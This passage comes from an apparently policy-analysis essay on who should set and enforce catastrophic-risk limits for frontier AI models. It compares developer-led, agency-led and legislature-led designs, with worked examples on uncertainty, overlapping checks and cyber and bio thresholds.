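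The outcome depends on how the statute deals with uncertainty. Suppose the judge thinks the institute has a 40 per cent chance of being right and the developer 60 per cent. If the institute has to show that the model probably exceeds the limit, it loses. If the limit applies to the average risk, weighted by those chances, the judge blocks the model, because that average is about 1 in 43,000 a year, more than twice the limit. If the legislature hasn't chosen between these rules, the judge sets part of the tolerance. Voters can blame legislators for the limit, but they can't remove a federal judge for an honest mistake.

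A foreign rival would weaken both the agency-led and the legislature-led designs. If the rival's model carries the same risk as the domestic one, keeping the domestic model off the market at best halves the combined risk, and it achieves nothing if attackers use the foreign model instead.

### How a divided system fails

None of the three designs makes anyone responsible for limiting the combined risk from all models. Caputo and colleagues point out that both this total risk and each company's share of it are hard to work out. A legislature could make one agency responsible for the total and let it tighten the limit for each model as the number of models grows. Somebody also has to reassess old models when attackers find a new way round their safeguards.

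Similarly, no single body was responsible for the shared thresholds that governments promised in Seoul. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that no authoritative, universally accepted set had yet appeared.

A divided system can also fail because each body assumes that another has checked. Suppose a developer, an evaluator and an agency each have a 90 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous flaw. If they search independently, all three miss it only one time in 1,000. If the evaluator and the agency just read the developer's report, they miss it whenever the developer does, which is one time in ten.

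Outside testing can be less thorough than it sounds. Behrens and Özcan report that an outside evaluator examining OpenAI's o1 model didn't have enough time for its tests. A regulator who knew only that an outsider had examined the model might have trusted the result too much. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risks can also be missed when one company builds on another's model. For example, a developer might test a model without internet access, and a software company might then connect it to customers' computers, assuming the developer had already dealt with hacking.

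A stated tolerance can also change when officials turn it into tests. Suppose a legislature forbids any model that would add more than 1 per cent to the yearly damage from cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage, and an FBI figure of $16.6 billion for losses reported to it in 2024. The limit would be about $5 billion using the worldwide estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure, so the officials who choose between them could change the limit about thirtyfold without amending the statute.

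Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to set a common numerical threshold. They outline one for future use, which covers mass-casualty attacks because companies' policies focus on those. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at just over 50 deaths, so a model could stay within this threshold and still create a serious risk of an attack that the law counts as catastrophic.

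The body that chose the limit could reduce this problem by approving the assumptions that matter most. In the hard case, a legislature could have decided beforehand to use the institute's estimate of attacks over the developer's. Companies may resist tying limits to tests so closely. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector experts were neutral on average about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other experts leaned in favour (+0.70).

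### Which design does best on which test

The developer-led design relies on the people who know most about what a model can do. In the hard case, however, the disagreement was about attackers, and the government knew more about them. A well-staffed agency with access to both kinds of evidence could know more than either the developer or the intelligence services alone.

The legislature-led design provides the strongest accountability for the limit itself, because voters can see which legislators voted for it. The agency-led design makes accountability clearer for decisions about individual models, since one named official grants or refuses each licence. The legislature-led design also comes closest to public consent, although its panel and voters would still represent only one country.

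Both public designs are more independent than the developer-led one, but ranking them against each other is harder. A number in a statute leaves a captured agency less room to be lenient, but companies can also lobby legislators and try to influence the tests. Judges have the least to gain from a release, but they depend on the two sides for evidence.

The developer-led design is the fastest. The other two designs can keep much of that speed if developers need permission to proceed with a model but can stop one immediately without it.

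The best design depends partly on how much weight each test deserves, and people can reasonably disagree about that. There is also little direct evidence, because neither the United States nor the European Union has required licences for frontier models or asked a citizens' panel to help set their risk limits. The best evidence comes from reactors and DNA laboratories, where regulators had years to correct a bad decision before the technology changed.
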